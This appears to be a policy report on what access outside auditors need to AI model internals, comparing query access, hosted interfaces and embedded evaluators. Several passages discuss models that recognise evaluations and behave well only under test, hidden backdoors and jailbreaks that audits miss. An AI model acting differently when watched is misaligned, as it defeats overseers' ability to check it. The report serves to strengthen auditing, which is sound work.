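# Standard interfaces to AI model internals for outside audits

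## What a model's internals are and what an auditor can do with them

An outside audit of an AI model is an examination of the model, and often of the company that built it, by people who do not work there. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a qualified party's systematic review of an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, to establish whether its statements are accurate and whether it meets the standards that apply. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) has a narrower scope, covering evaluations of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, that confirm or add evidence to safety claims. Some audits check for a single problem, such as the yearly bias audit that New York City's Local Law 144 requires for software that screens job applicants.

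*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes external auditors, whom the audited organisation hires, from third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, whom it does not. Writers on frontier AI mostly use "third-party" for both. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and a handful of specialist organisations audit frontier models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four of these specialists: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their independence is limited. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

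For that evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a "railfree" version with safeguards removed, and the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its final answer. METR accessed all of this through an API, a channel for sending requests from one program to another. It could choose among versions of the model and see text that ordinary users do not see, but it only sent prompts and read replies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside evaluations of frontier models have worked this way. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI opened their most capable internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but even this expanded the range of models METR could test more than what it could do with them.

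### From tokens to text

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, then passes these lists through its hidden layers, a long series of similar calculations between input and output.

Each layer changes every token's list in two steps. The attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, so "bank" gets different numbers after "river" than after "savings". The feed-forward step works on each token separately. It multiplies the list by learned numbers, passes the results through a simple function (one common choice turns negative values into zero), multiplies again, and adds the result back to the list.

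A model's internals are its weights and activations. The weights are the learned multipliers, which stay the same from one prompt to the next. The activations are the numbers the model computes anew for each prompt.

After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list of numbers into one raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. To get probabilities, the software raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The logarithm of a token's probability is its log-probability. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

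A user sees only the output tokens. Meta's openly published Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and produces 8,192 numbers per token at each layer, so one token produces 655,360 activations, not counting the intermediate values inside a layer. A thousand-token prompt produces about 655 million.

### The operations, on a network with two hidden values

A network small enough to check by hand has the same parts. Its input is a single number x, and it computes:

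h1 = 2x

h2 = max(0, x − 1)

output = h1 − 2·h2

Here h1 and h2 are the activations. The output is the logit for the word "yes", the logit for "no" is always zero, and the software prints whichever word has the higher logit.

An auditor queries the network by choosing an input and reading what the network prints. It prints "yes" for inputs 3, 1 and 0.25. An auditor who can only query the network can try as many inputs as time and money allow and study the pattern of outputs, but cannot see how the network computed them.

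An auditor who can read logits sees the scores behind the model's words as well as the words themselves. Input 0.25 has a logit of 0.5 and input 3 has a logit of 2, which correspond to probabilities for "yes" of about 62% and 88%. If the software samples words at random according to their probabilities, an auditor without logits can estimate the 88% by repeating the query, but a hundred repeats leave a standard error of about three percentage points. A single log-probability gives the exact figure. Logits do not distinguish all inputs, however, since inputs 3 and 1 both have a logit of 2.

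Reading activations does separate them. The network gives inputs 3 and 1 the same score, but the hidden values (h1, h2) are (6, 2) for input 3 and (2, 0) for input 1. No one can interpret a real model's hundreds of thousands of activations by eye, so auditors often train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations and detects some property, such as whether a reply is a lie. A probe for the toy network could be as simple as "h2 is above zero", which picks out every input greater than 1.

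In patching, the auditor replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run and lets the calculation continue. For example, replacing h2 in the run on input 3 with 0, its value in the run on input 1, raises the output from 2 to 6. This shows that h2 was lowering the output by 4, a causal effect for which the readings (6, 2) and (2, 0) alone are only weak evidence. Steering also requires permission to write to activations, but the auditor adds a chosen vector instead of copying a value from another run. Adding (0, −1) to the hidden values for input 3 changes them to (6, 1) and the output to 4. In a language model, the vector would represent a concept that the auditor wants to strengthen or weaken in the model's behaviour.

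A gradient is the rate at which a chosen quantity changes when an input, activation or weight changes slightly. The gradient of the output with respect to (h1, h2) is (1, −2), so a small rise in h1 raises the output by the same amount, and a small rise in h2 lowers it by twice as much. At x = 3, the gradient with respect to the input is zero, because a larger x raises both hidden values and their effects on the output cancel. An auditor who changed the input slightly and watched only the output would miss these two sizeable, opposing effects.

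Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights. Suppose the auditor retrains the network until the −2 in the last line becomes −1. Input 3 now gives 4, and input 1 still gives 2. The network already represented the two inputs differently, and retraining made that difference show in the output. For a language model, the auditor would supply example texts or, for more control, a loss function, the formula for the error that training tries to reduce.

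Finally, the auditor may hold the weights, which here means a copy of the handful of numbers in the three formulas. The auditor can then perform every operation above on their own machines, or give the model away, without the company's permission or knowledge. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares the auditing techniques that each kind of access allows. In that comparison, holding the weights adds only the ability to copy them to what an auditor could do by running arbitrary processes on the model indirectly.

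How much the internals matter depends on what the audit is asking. A second network with one hidden value, k = max(0, 1 − x), and output 2 − 2k gives exactly the same output as the first network for every possible input (2x up to 1, and 2 from there on), so no number of queries can tell the two apart. But k is zero for both input 1 and input 3, so the second network's hidden value does not distinguish those inputs, and changing its −2 to −1 leaves the output for input 3 at 2. An auditor checking whether a hiring tool currently favours men can ignore such internal differences, since the two networks would treat every applicant identically. They matter to an auditor who wants to know what a model has learned but does not show, or what it would do after a customer retrained it.

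*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) ranks the levels of access in its experiments from least to most, starting with the model's output, then logits, then the last hidden layer, and so on inward to the first. This ranking works because the experiments vary only how much the auditor may read. It doesn't include patching, gradients or fine-tuning. These operations can't be ranked as neatly, because a company can offer a fine-tuning service without revealing any activations, and permission to read every activation doesn't let an auditor retrain the model.

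Some operations can partly replace others. An auditor with permission to alter activations could raise h2 from 2 to 2.1, watch the output fall from 2 to 1.8, and work out the slope of −2 without requesting a gradient. Finding every slope this way takes two extra runs in the toy network, but in Llama 3 70B it would take one for each of those 655,360 numbers per token. An ordinary gradient calculation covers them all in a single backward pass.

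### Why "white-box" and "grey-box" settle little

Most of the literature describes access with three labels from software testing: black-box for queries alone, grey-box for a partial view of the internals, and white-box for a full view. The detailed definitions differ between papers. The table compares those of Casper and colleagues and Cen and Alur with those in two later works. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a taxonomy of access, and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) is written for investigators of AI incidents.

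| What the auditor gets | Casper and colleagues | Cen and Alur | Charnock and colleagues (taxonomy) | Dehghantanha and Homayoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | Grey | Grey | Grey | Not placed |
| Activations | Grey if limited, white if full | Not placed | Grey to observe, white to view and change in full | White |
| Fine-tuning | White | Between black-box and holding the weights | Grey on custom data, white with a custom loss function | Not placed |
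| Weights | White | White | Not listed | White |
| Training data | Separate: "outside-the-box" | Typically not part of white | Separate: "model information" | White |
| System prompt and other deployment details | Separate: "outside-the-box" | Not placed | Separate: "model information" | Grey |

The disagreement over grey-box access has the largest practical consequences. If a law required companies to give auditors "grey-box access", a company using Dehghantanha and Homayoun's definition could hand over server logs, prompts and the documents its system retrieves, but no activations. Under Charnock and colleagues' taxonomy, the term would cover activations, logits and fine-tuning on the auditor's own data. The term "white-box access" is also ambiguous. Cen and Alur include the training procedure and source code in it, while Casper and colleagues treat both as "outside-the-box" information,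 which an auditor with all the model's weights might not have.

Access to logits has been called black-box, grey-box and white-box. The taxonomy puts it under grey-box. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) note that access to a classifier's probabilities is often called "gray-box" and access to its logits sometimes "white-box". This distinction is odd for the yes-or-no classifiers they study, because either number can be calculated from the other. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-6 Astra looked for planted flaws in medical models. Its title calls the models black-box, even though the auditing tool returned log-odds, which are the logits for such models.

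Researchers in the same field also define levels of access differently. Charnock and colleagues count raw chain of thought as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box, even though the two papers appeared in the same month and share two authors, Stephen Casper and Aidan Homewood. Brundage and colleagues also count training data as part of white-box access, which Casper's 2024 paper did not.

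Dehghantanha and Homayoun concede that their labels are "a coarse procedural shorthand". That may be enough for a conversation, but a contract, a law or a published audit needs more precise terms. Brundage and colleagues provide them in an appendix that lists kinds of access separately, including sampling, fine-tuning, activations and gradients, and weights. From here on, this report also names the specific operation, and uses "white-box" or "grey-box" only when discussing an author's own use of those terms.

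### What companies should open

Three positions dominate the argument over what outside auditors should get. The first is to guarantee them query access and supply ample data and computing power. Cen and Alur hold that query access is the minimum for a meaningful audit, though not always sufficient, and Goyal and colleagues find that data and computing power can sometimes make up for missing access to internals. The second is to build an interface, hosted on the developer's own servers, through which auditors could read and patch the model's internals, take gradients and fine-tune without holding the weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. The third is to put auditors inside the company, with access to staff, systems and documents comparable to an employee's. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend this, as does Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are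 necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), which argues that tests of a finished model come too late to catch dangers that arise during development.

These three approaches can be combined, and few advocates of one would reject the other two outright. The advocates disagree about how much each operation adds to what an audit can find, and whether a single interface can serve models that companies build in different ways. They also disagree about how much proprietary information each kind of access reveals, since outsiders can infer details of a model's architecture even from its logits. If companies will not open their models voluntarily, someone has to decide what a regulator may demand and who writes the technical standard for it.

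## The case for query access with enough data and computing power

The two arguments for relying on queries instead of bargaining with companies over model internals are that an auditor can learn a great deal from a model's replies and that companies have good reasons to keep the rest private.

### Why start from queries

Cen and Alur argue for query access by comparing four things a company could show an auditor: the training data, the training procedure, the architecture without its weights, and the trained model. Only the trained model gives direct evidence about the system people will use, because the same data, procedure or architecture can produce many different models, some fairer or more accurate than others. Sending the model queries is the least intrusive way to examine it, which Cen and Alur compare to crash-testing a car without inspecting every component. An auditor can still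 learn something from the other three. Around 2017, for example, one formula behind Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like", which amplified emotional posts, and an auditor who had read the formula might have asked the company to justify it.

Query tests are also easy to standardise. They depend only on the form of the inputs and outputs, so an auditor can rerun the same test after a company changes its model's architecture, or run it on a competitor's model. A test that reads activations from a particular layer may have to be redesigned each time. Most companies already offer query access to their customers, which makes it a strong candidate for a common interface across companies.

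Cen and Alur add that software is easier to test than people. Hiring managers who know about an audit can misreport whom they would hire, and they can't review thousands of extra applications. A hiring model can review that many, and Cen and Alur write that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". That assumption is reasonable for a simple classifier, which performs the same calculation whoever sends the query, but much less safe for a language model.

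Cen and Alur also propose a statistical way to decide when an auditor needs more than queries. The auditor first writes the legal requirement as a quantity that must not exceed zero, such as the gap between men's and women's selection rates minus the largest gap allowed. Next, the auditor chooses a starting presumption, such as that the model complies, and an acceptable rate of false accusations. The auditor then works out what evidence would overturn the presumption. New York's bias audits concern selection rates, which an auditor with a suitable set of applicants can estimate from queries. An audit of whether a model has unlearned some data may need more than queries.

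The starting presumption also affects how much data auditors get. A company benefits from handing over as little as possible when the auditor has to prove a violation, but it has a reason to share more when it has to prove compliance.

### What companies want to protect

Companies have favoured query tests for years. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system than access to its source code, such as "input/output auditing". Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated. Google (2023) later argued that access to proprietary systems should remain "a measure of last resort". More recently, BSA, a software industry group, objected to a proposed EU rule that would give evaluators every level of access a company's employees have, because the rule did not tie that access to the evaluation's purpose.

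Anthropic and OpenAI fear that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). An outside auditor who only sends queries has much less information to take. Privacy law also favours limiting access. Cen and Alur point to the EU's data protection regulation, which requires any handling of personal data, including in audits, to be necessary and proportionate.

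Outside testing through query access can still conflict with security and confidentiality. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used ordinary API access to infer features of a model, extract its training text and train imitations of it. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, writes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that one obstacle to repeating a company's tests is that the testing techniques may be sensitive. Anita Chen, speaking for Google, said that even submitting language models for evaluation may conflict with privacy, security and trade secrets.

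### A blinded audit of 32 medical models

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* reports a direct test of what an auditor can find through queries. Two researchers in Tianjin trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial. Each model used 25 facts about a patient to predict either death within six months, or death or dependency at six months. The researchers then made three flawed copies of each model, giving 24 flawed models and 8 clean ones:

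- Eight copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients. The flaw lowered the log-odds by 1, enough to turn a predicted risk of 50% into 27%.
- Eight reversed the effect of an established risk factor, such as age or unconsciousness.
- Eight had a sudden jump or drop in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, audited each of the 32 models three times without being told which had flaws. It had one tool, which ran the code it wrote and returned the audited model's log-odds for any patients it invented. A typical audit took 12 tool calls and 16 minutes.

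Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the effective sample size is 24 models, and the 95% confidence interval is 80% to 99%.

Astra did much worse on false alarms, listing at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models. Across all the runs, 60% of its 1,089 checkable reports failed a check the researchers had fixed in advance. Most of these described something real but too small to pass, while 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. Astra listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful runs. But the first item could also be a false alarm about a clean model, so someone would have to check it, which further queries make possible.

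The researchers wrote a simple script to detect those three kinds of flaw, and it found all 24. Astra's prompt also named the three kinds, so the test doesn't show what either would find if nobody knew what to look for.

The researchers loaded the weights for only two models, both clean neural networks. Astra wrote a simplified formula to imitate each network. On average, the formulas accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' log-odds when Astra had the weights and 94.7% when it did not. Because neither network had a flaw to find, this comparison provides little evidence about whether weights help an auditor find flaws.

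In an earlier study, *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained a small network on simulated records of patients with brain haemorrhages. The records missed many deaths among women farmers over 65. When Astra could run code, it identified this group in all three runs with the weights and all three without. In larger networks, with up to 38,401 weights, it recovered the planted relationship in 27 of 27 runs with the weights and 12 of 12 without. When Astra had only the printed weights and couldn't run code, it was already unreliable on networks of 3,457 weights. For these models, Astra needed computing power but not access to the weights, except when the task was to repair the network.

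### How far the result carries to language models

Most differences between these medical models and a frontier language model make the medical models easier to audit. Of the 25 inputs to the stroke models, 21 are yes-or-no facts. Those 21 inputs have about two million possible combinations, few enough for a program to try them all. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^50 possible ten-token prompts. A stroke model also returns one number, while a language model returns text that someone has to judge as harmful or not.

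The planted flaws were also easy to encounter. The underestimated subgroups covered 6% to 13% of patients, so a random sample of 100 would normally include several affected patients. By contrast, a flaw in a language model might appear only in response to a single phrase. Liu and Yang suggest that clinical models may be easier to audit because they have few inputs and respond smoothly to them. Goyal and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, since data and computing power mattered most for measuring bias in small classifiers, but access to internals mattered more for detecting lies in large language models.

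### What more queries buy

If an auditor draws *n* test prompts at random from the situations of interest, and the model fails in a fraction *p* of all those situations, the measured failure rate will typically differ from *p* by about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), the standard error. When *p* is 10%, the standard error is three percentage points with 100 queries and 0.3 points with 10,000, so a hundred times as many queries make the estimate ten times as precise.

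| True failure rate | Standard error, 100 queries | Standard error, 10,000 queries | Chance of seeing no failures in 100 | Chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 points | 0.3 points | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 1 point | 0.1 points | 37% | Practically zero |
| 0.01% | 0.1 points | 0.01 points | 99% | 37% |

The amount of data can decide the outcome of a bias audit. If a hiring model selects about half of each group, the standard error of the gap between groups is seven percentage points with 100 applicants per group and 0.7 points with 10,000. An auditor could not reliably distinguish a real gap of five points from noise with the smaller sample, but would easily detect it with the larger one.

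Finding rare failures takes far more queries. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) shows that if a fraction ε of random test inputs triggers a failure, an auditor needs about ln(1/η)/ε queries to keep the chance of missing it below η. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, that is about 3/ε, or 30,000 queries for a failure on one prompt in 10,000 and three million for one in a million. This is why the case for query access depends on computing power as well as access. An auditor can do better than random testing by following up on suspicious replies, but only if the failures have some pattern. Srivastava also proves that if the triggers have no pattern, *m* queries have at most an *m*ε chance of hitting any of them, however the auditor chooses the queries.

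### When the model behaves differently under test

All these figures describe the model's behaviour on the auditor's inputs. Srivastava gives the example of someone who lives where it snows all the time and buys a self-driving car whose test data contain almost no snow. More queries of the same kind would barely help, but the auditor could fix the problem by testing in snow.

Sending more queries does not help if the bad behaviour appears only when the model is not being tested. A model might fail on 5% of customers' requests but never on a request it recognises as a test. An auditor who sent it 10,000 recognisable tests would see no failures and conclude, with 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is below about 0.03%. Sending a million would lower that bound further, but the model would still fail on 5% of customers' requests.

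Srivastava puts a lower limit on the auditor's average error in the worst case:

(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)^*m*

Here *m* is the number of queries, ε is the share of test inputs that trigger the bad behaviour, δ is the share in ordinary use, and *L* is how much worse the outcome is on those inputs. If ε is zero, the second factor is 1 for every *m*, so the limit never shrinks. Goyal and colleagues cite evidence that language models often recognise evaluations, so this is also a practical concern.

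### The reply from the size of the input space

Casper and colleagues argue that a model accepts too many inputs for anyone to understand it fully from queries. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and typical test sets miss jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers planted in training). The choice of tests can also bias the result, and a company that knows the tests can adjust the model's replies to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

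The objection that queries can't cover every possible input is weak against audits that measure an average failure rate. A sample of 10,000 random queries estimates that rate equally well whether there are two million possible inputs or 10^50, because the standard error doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs. The objection is strong when a single failure would be a disaster, because the auditor then needs to know that no input causes one, and sampling can't establish that.

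Casper and colleagues also object that queries don't let an auditor study a model separately from the filters around it. Companies can address this objection without giving auditors access to the internals, as OpenAI did when it gave METR a version of a model without safeguards.

### What would have to be true for this view to win

Query access would be enough if audits mostly measured how often a model misbehaves, and if the test inputs resembled real use closely enough that neither the model nor the company treated them differently. Bias audits of hiring software come close to this. For frontier models, the most promising approach is probably to replay real customers' requests, which would require generous access to data and bring back the problem of customers' privacy.

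Data from real use might explain some of the advantage that people credit to internals. Srivastava proves that an auditor who can read a model's internals well enough can estimate its risk reliably, but that auditor also has inputs from ordinary use, which the query-only auditors in the other proofs never see. The proofs therefore don't show how much of the advantage comes from the internals.

Dangerous failures would also have to be common enough, or patterned enough, for an auditor to find within budget. This is plausible for bias and everyday errors, but much less so for a deliberately hidden backdoor. Liu and Yang's results would be much stronger evidence for the query view if an auditor could repeat them on large language models, with rare flaws of kinds the auditor hadn't been told about.

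## The case for a hosted interface to model internals

An auditor who suspects that a model has a hidden trigger or recognises tests gains little from sending more queries. Handing over the weights would give an outsider the developer's most valuable asset. A hosted interface is a compromise that lets the auditor work on the internals while the model stays on the developer's servers.

### Structured access

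The idea began as a way to prevent misuse. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) asked how developers could let people use a powerful model without letting them use it for harm. Publishing the weights gives up control, because anyone can then retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Publishing everything except one crucial part also works badly. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the final code that produces text, because its replies were often offensive. Users either got no text or found a substitute for the missing code online and got the whole chatbot.

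Shevlane's solution, structured access, is for the developer to let people use a model without giving them a copy of it. OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example. Approved users sent prompts to OpenAI's servers, and the company could monitor what they did, change the rules and cut off their access. A developer can't do any of this once people have downloaded a model.

Shevlane discusses audits of internals only briefly, suggesting that developers could let outside researchers run interpretability analyses, which study how a model computes its outputs. In one arrangement Shevlane describes, the researcher uploads an analysis program, and the developer runs it and sends back the results. In the other, approved researchers get deeper access through the interface and agree not to share anything that would help someone reproduce the model. Uploading a program suits a test that the auditor has already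 designed, while live access suits an auditor who needs to see one result before choosing the next step.

Shevlane also anticipates the objection that structured access gives developers too much power, because they choose who gets access. Governments could require a minimum level of access for interpretability tests, or independent bodies could set the standard. But according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), frontier companies still largely determine what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public learns.

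### What researchers asked for in 2023

To find out what access researchers needed, Bucknall and Trager analysed 66 AI safety papers published since 2020 and interviewed 12 researchers for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023). Of the papers, 32 studied models that the researchers or their employers had built, 22 studied openly published models, and only 6 relied entirely on an API. None of the 25 interpretability papers were among those 6, which is unsurprising because commercial APIs didn't expose internals. Seven interviewees, all academics, said access largely determined which projects they took on.

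From this evidence, Bucknall and Trager designed a "research API" with five additions to ordinary querying:

- **Stable versions.** Companies would keep a model available after releasing its successor, so that researchers could repeat old experiments and compare the two.
- **Logits and control over sampling.** Researchers would see the scores behind each token and choose how the software picks among them.
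- **Fine-tuning.** Researchers could at least train the model on their own examples, and would know what procedure the company used to do it.
- **Documentation.** Companies would identify the exact model and describe its size, training data and fine-tuning.
- **Model families.** Researchers could compare related models that differ in one respect, such as size.

Control over sampling matters because a single setting can hide a behaviour. The usual setting is temperature, a number by which the software divides every logit before calculating probabilities. Suppose a model chooses between a safe token with a logit of 0 and a harmful one with a logit of −4.6. At a temperature of 1, it picks the harmful token about 1% of the time. At 2, it does so about 9% of the time, and at 0.5, about 0.01%. An auditor limited to a temperature of 0.5 would need about a hundred times as many queries to see the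 harmful token as often as at a temperature of 1.

Poor documentation can ruin an otherwise careful study. Bucknall and Trager describe a writer who attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the model had never been trained that way.

The research API had no functions for reading or changing activations. Bucknall and Trager left them out because internals were sensitive and the methods that used them were immature. Their interviewees also thought querying was enough for many evaluations at the time, though perhaps not for those of future models. The best-researched early design is therefore stronger evidence for better query access and fine-tuning than for a hosted interface to internals.

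Their wider taxonomy includes an idea that such an interface could use. A researcher can train a probe on activations without seeing their values, or switch off part of a model without knowing what that part contained. One interviewee thought that researchers could map some of a model's structure without seeing the numbers, but another said that interpretability needed "full code access to the model in some complicated way", and that no API could yet provide it.

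Bucknall and Trager proposed giving many researchers limited access and a smaller, more trusted group access to sensitive functions under confidentiality agreements. A board independent of the company's own research could decide each request for access. They concede that someone would have to decide who belongs in each group and what counts as research, and that confidentiality could prevent researchers from publishing their results. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) went further on independence, recommending that policymakers create a research access programme with an independent mediator.

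### From research to audits

Casper and colleagues object to the limits of queries and argue for giving auditors access to model internals. Auditors could then use gradients to find which changes to an input push the model towards a harmful reply, instead of searching blindly. They could also alter activations directly. If a model still behaves safely when an auditor disturbs its internal state, that is better evidence of safety than good replies to a set of prompts. Auditors could also fine-tune the model on a few examples, which can bring back abilities that safety training has only suppressed.

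One of their examples concerns sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. An auditor who can only query the model can ask the same questions as a conservative and as a liberal and compare the replies, but might miss the question that reveals a difference. With access to activations, the auditor could train a classifier to detect the user's politics. If the activations don't contain that information, the model can't use it to flatter the user, but an audit will rarely be able to show this. A capable model that has just read "I'm a conservative" probably represents that fact, whether or not it affects the reply, and a classifier may fail to find it only because the classifier is poor.

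This argument is mostly about which techniques become possible, and doesn't establish how many more problems auditors would find. The paper also observes that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who used gradients on an openly published model and then tried the resulting prompts on the closed models. This weakens the argument, because an auditor who can only query a closed model can do the same, although the method works only when the two models share a weakness.

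Casper and colleagues also worry about weak audits becoming normal. A company can use a weak audit to gain trust it hasn't earned, and regulators may adopt such audits as their standard. The researchers want the auditor's level of access disclosed in every audit, so that readers can judge the result.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 already did a small part of what the paper's "de facto white-box" interface would do, by letting customers change weights they never saw. The paper also describes a "flexible query API", in which auditors get complete access to a mock model and mock data, write their tests there, and submit them for the company to run on the real ones. Auditors could find bugs before submitting anything, which would fix a practical problem with Shevlane's uploaded programs. They would still have to wait for the real model's results before following up on anything unexpected.

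Documentation would save auditors a great deal of work too. Developers can spend weeks or months finding settings that make fine-tuning work well, and an auditor without those settings may get a poor result and wrongly conclude that the model lacks an ability. Casper and colleagues also propose a process for settling disputes over particular requests, since some combinations of outputs could expose the weights. They call the design of a comprehensive, flexible and secure interface an open research problem.

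### Three levels of access

By 2026, there were several arguments for deeper access but no common way to describe how much an evaluator had received. Charnock and colleagues propose a taxonomy for evaluations of dangerous capabilities that treats access to the model, information about it and time separately, then combines them into access levels AL1 to AL3. The first table gives each method's depth in the taxonomy and the level at which evaluators would first receive it.

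| Access method | Depth in the taxonomy | First included at |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the model before release | Black-box | AL1 |
| Querying versions saved at different points in training | Black-box | AL1 |
| Querying a "helpful-only" version, without training to refuse | Black-box | AL1 |
| Reading the raw chain of thought | Black-box | AL1 |
| Switching safety filters on and off | Black-box | AL1 |
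| Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, without content filters | Grey-box | AL2 |
| Choosing the sampling method | Grey-box | AL2 |
| Reading log-probabilities | Grey-box | AL2 |
| Reading the safety filters' responses | Grey-box | AL2 |
| Reading logits | Grey-box | AL3 |
| Reading activations | Grey-box | AL3 |
| Viewing and changing activations, gradients and logits in full | White-box | AL3 |
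| Fine-tuning with a custom loss function | White-box | AL3 |
| Inspecting and testing the safety filters directly | White-box | AL3 |

Each level also comes with more information, and in the case of AL3 with more time.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Topics and sources left out, topics with both harmful and legitimate uses, areas covered by fine-tuning, and the intended behaviour | Nothing | A breakdown of the datasets and how the company selected and filtered them |
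| Deployment | System prompt, tools and permissions | Non-public tool configurations and sampling settings | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
| Company's own evaluations | Statements about the tests, including conflicting results | Detailed methods | Full reports, transcripts and tests of safeguards |
| Safeguards | A list, the filters' design and their measured performance | Nothing | Filter thresholds, safety training data and rules on staff access |
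| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for the largest jumps, especially when a release decision depends on the result. They believe these levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

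The two tables are also inconsistent about grey-box access. Charnock and colleagues describe AL2 as "grey-box" access, and their taxonomy counts reading activations as grey-box, but their list of what AL2 provides does not include activations. Their main practical conclusion is that AL2 is "clearly within reach" for frontier companies, but a company could meet that level without letting an evaluator read any activations. A hosted interface to internals belongs to AL3, which they called experimental in January 2026 because outside evaluators had not tried such access on a closed model.

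They also report that evaluators often get far less than 20 business days. They cite Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which outside evaluators had for only a week each. Two models from one company can't establish what is typical across the industry, but they show how demanding the scheme is, since even AL1 would give evaluators about four times as long.

Time matters more when evaluators have access to internals. Charnock and colleagues argue that in one to three weeks, evaluators can run familiar tests but usually can't design new ones, adapt old ones or rerun failures. An evaluator who has to learn a company's interface, train a probe and check that the probe works may run out of time before testing anything. Some kinds of access can save time. For example, log-probabilities give precise estimates from fewer samples. But Charnock and colleagues don't think one kind of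 access can generally replace another. Even an evaluator with the full training data would still struggle to find a backdoor through queries.

### The Apollo Research and AVERI proposal

Evaluation awareness gave the argument for internals new urgency in 2026. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, an evaluator needs some way to detect that recognition or suppress it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, sets out what evaluators should receive:

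- Raw chain of thought, in which a model sometimes writes that it appears to be in a test.
- Fine-tuning, and versions of the model with reduced safeguards, which may reveal tendencies that safety training has hidden.
- Intermediate activations, which may show that a model recognises a test even when it doesn't write so.
- Steerable endpoints, which are connections to a version of the model whose awareness of being tested the evaluator can turn down. Anthropic has used this kind of steering in its own tests.
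- Access parity, meaning access equivalent to what the company's own evaluators used.

The text is slightly inconsistent about activations. Its final recommendations include them in the minimum access for every evaluator, but an earlier passage recommends them by default where someone can "reasonably" suspect evaluation awareness or deliberate underperformance. This may matter little, because Apollo Research also tells evaluators to assume that evaluation awareness is always present. Apollo Research carries out such evaluations, so it would benefit from the access it recommends.

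Compared with AL2, the proposal adds activations and, in some cases, steering. Its standing minimum doesn't include gradients, so an evaluator who needed them would have to rely on parity.

### How parity differs from a fixed list

A fixed list specifies the functions companies should provide. Compliance is easy to check, and an auditor can expect the same functions at every company. But someone has to update the list as methods improve. A list from 2023 based on Bucknall and Trager's research API would have included logits and fine-tuning, but not the steering that Anthropic now uses.

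Under a parity rule, if a company's safety team starts using a new tool in its evaluations, outside evaluators become entitled to an equivalent one, and nobody has to rewrite the rule. The rule also weakens the objection that a method is too immature or impractical, since the company has already relied on it.

The weakness of parity is that it gives outside evaluators only the kinds of access the company chose to use in its own testing. If one company steers its model during testing and another only sends prompts, outside evaluators could steer the first company's model but only prompt the second's, where they may need deeper access most. A company could also reduce the access it must give outsiders by doing less testing itself. Parity therefore works better on top of a fixed minimum, and Apollo Research proposes both. Under that minimum, the second company would still have to provide activations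 and fine-tuning, but not steering.

Parity also requires outsiders to know what the insiders did. They would need at least the description of internal evaluation methods that Charnock and colleagues include in AL2. Apollo Research allows an exception when a company can "demonstrate" that equivalent access is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well, but it doesn't say who would judge this. If the company does, the exception could make the parity requirement ineffective.

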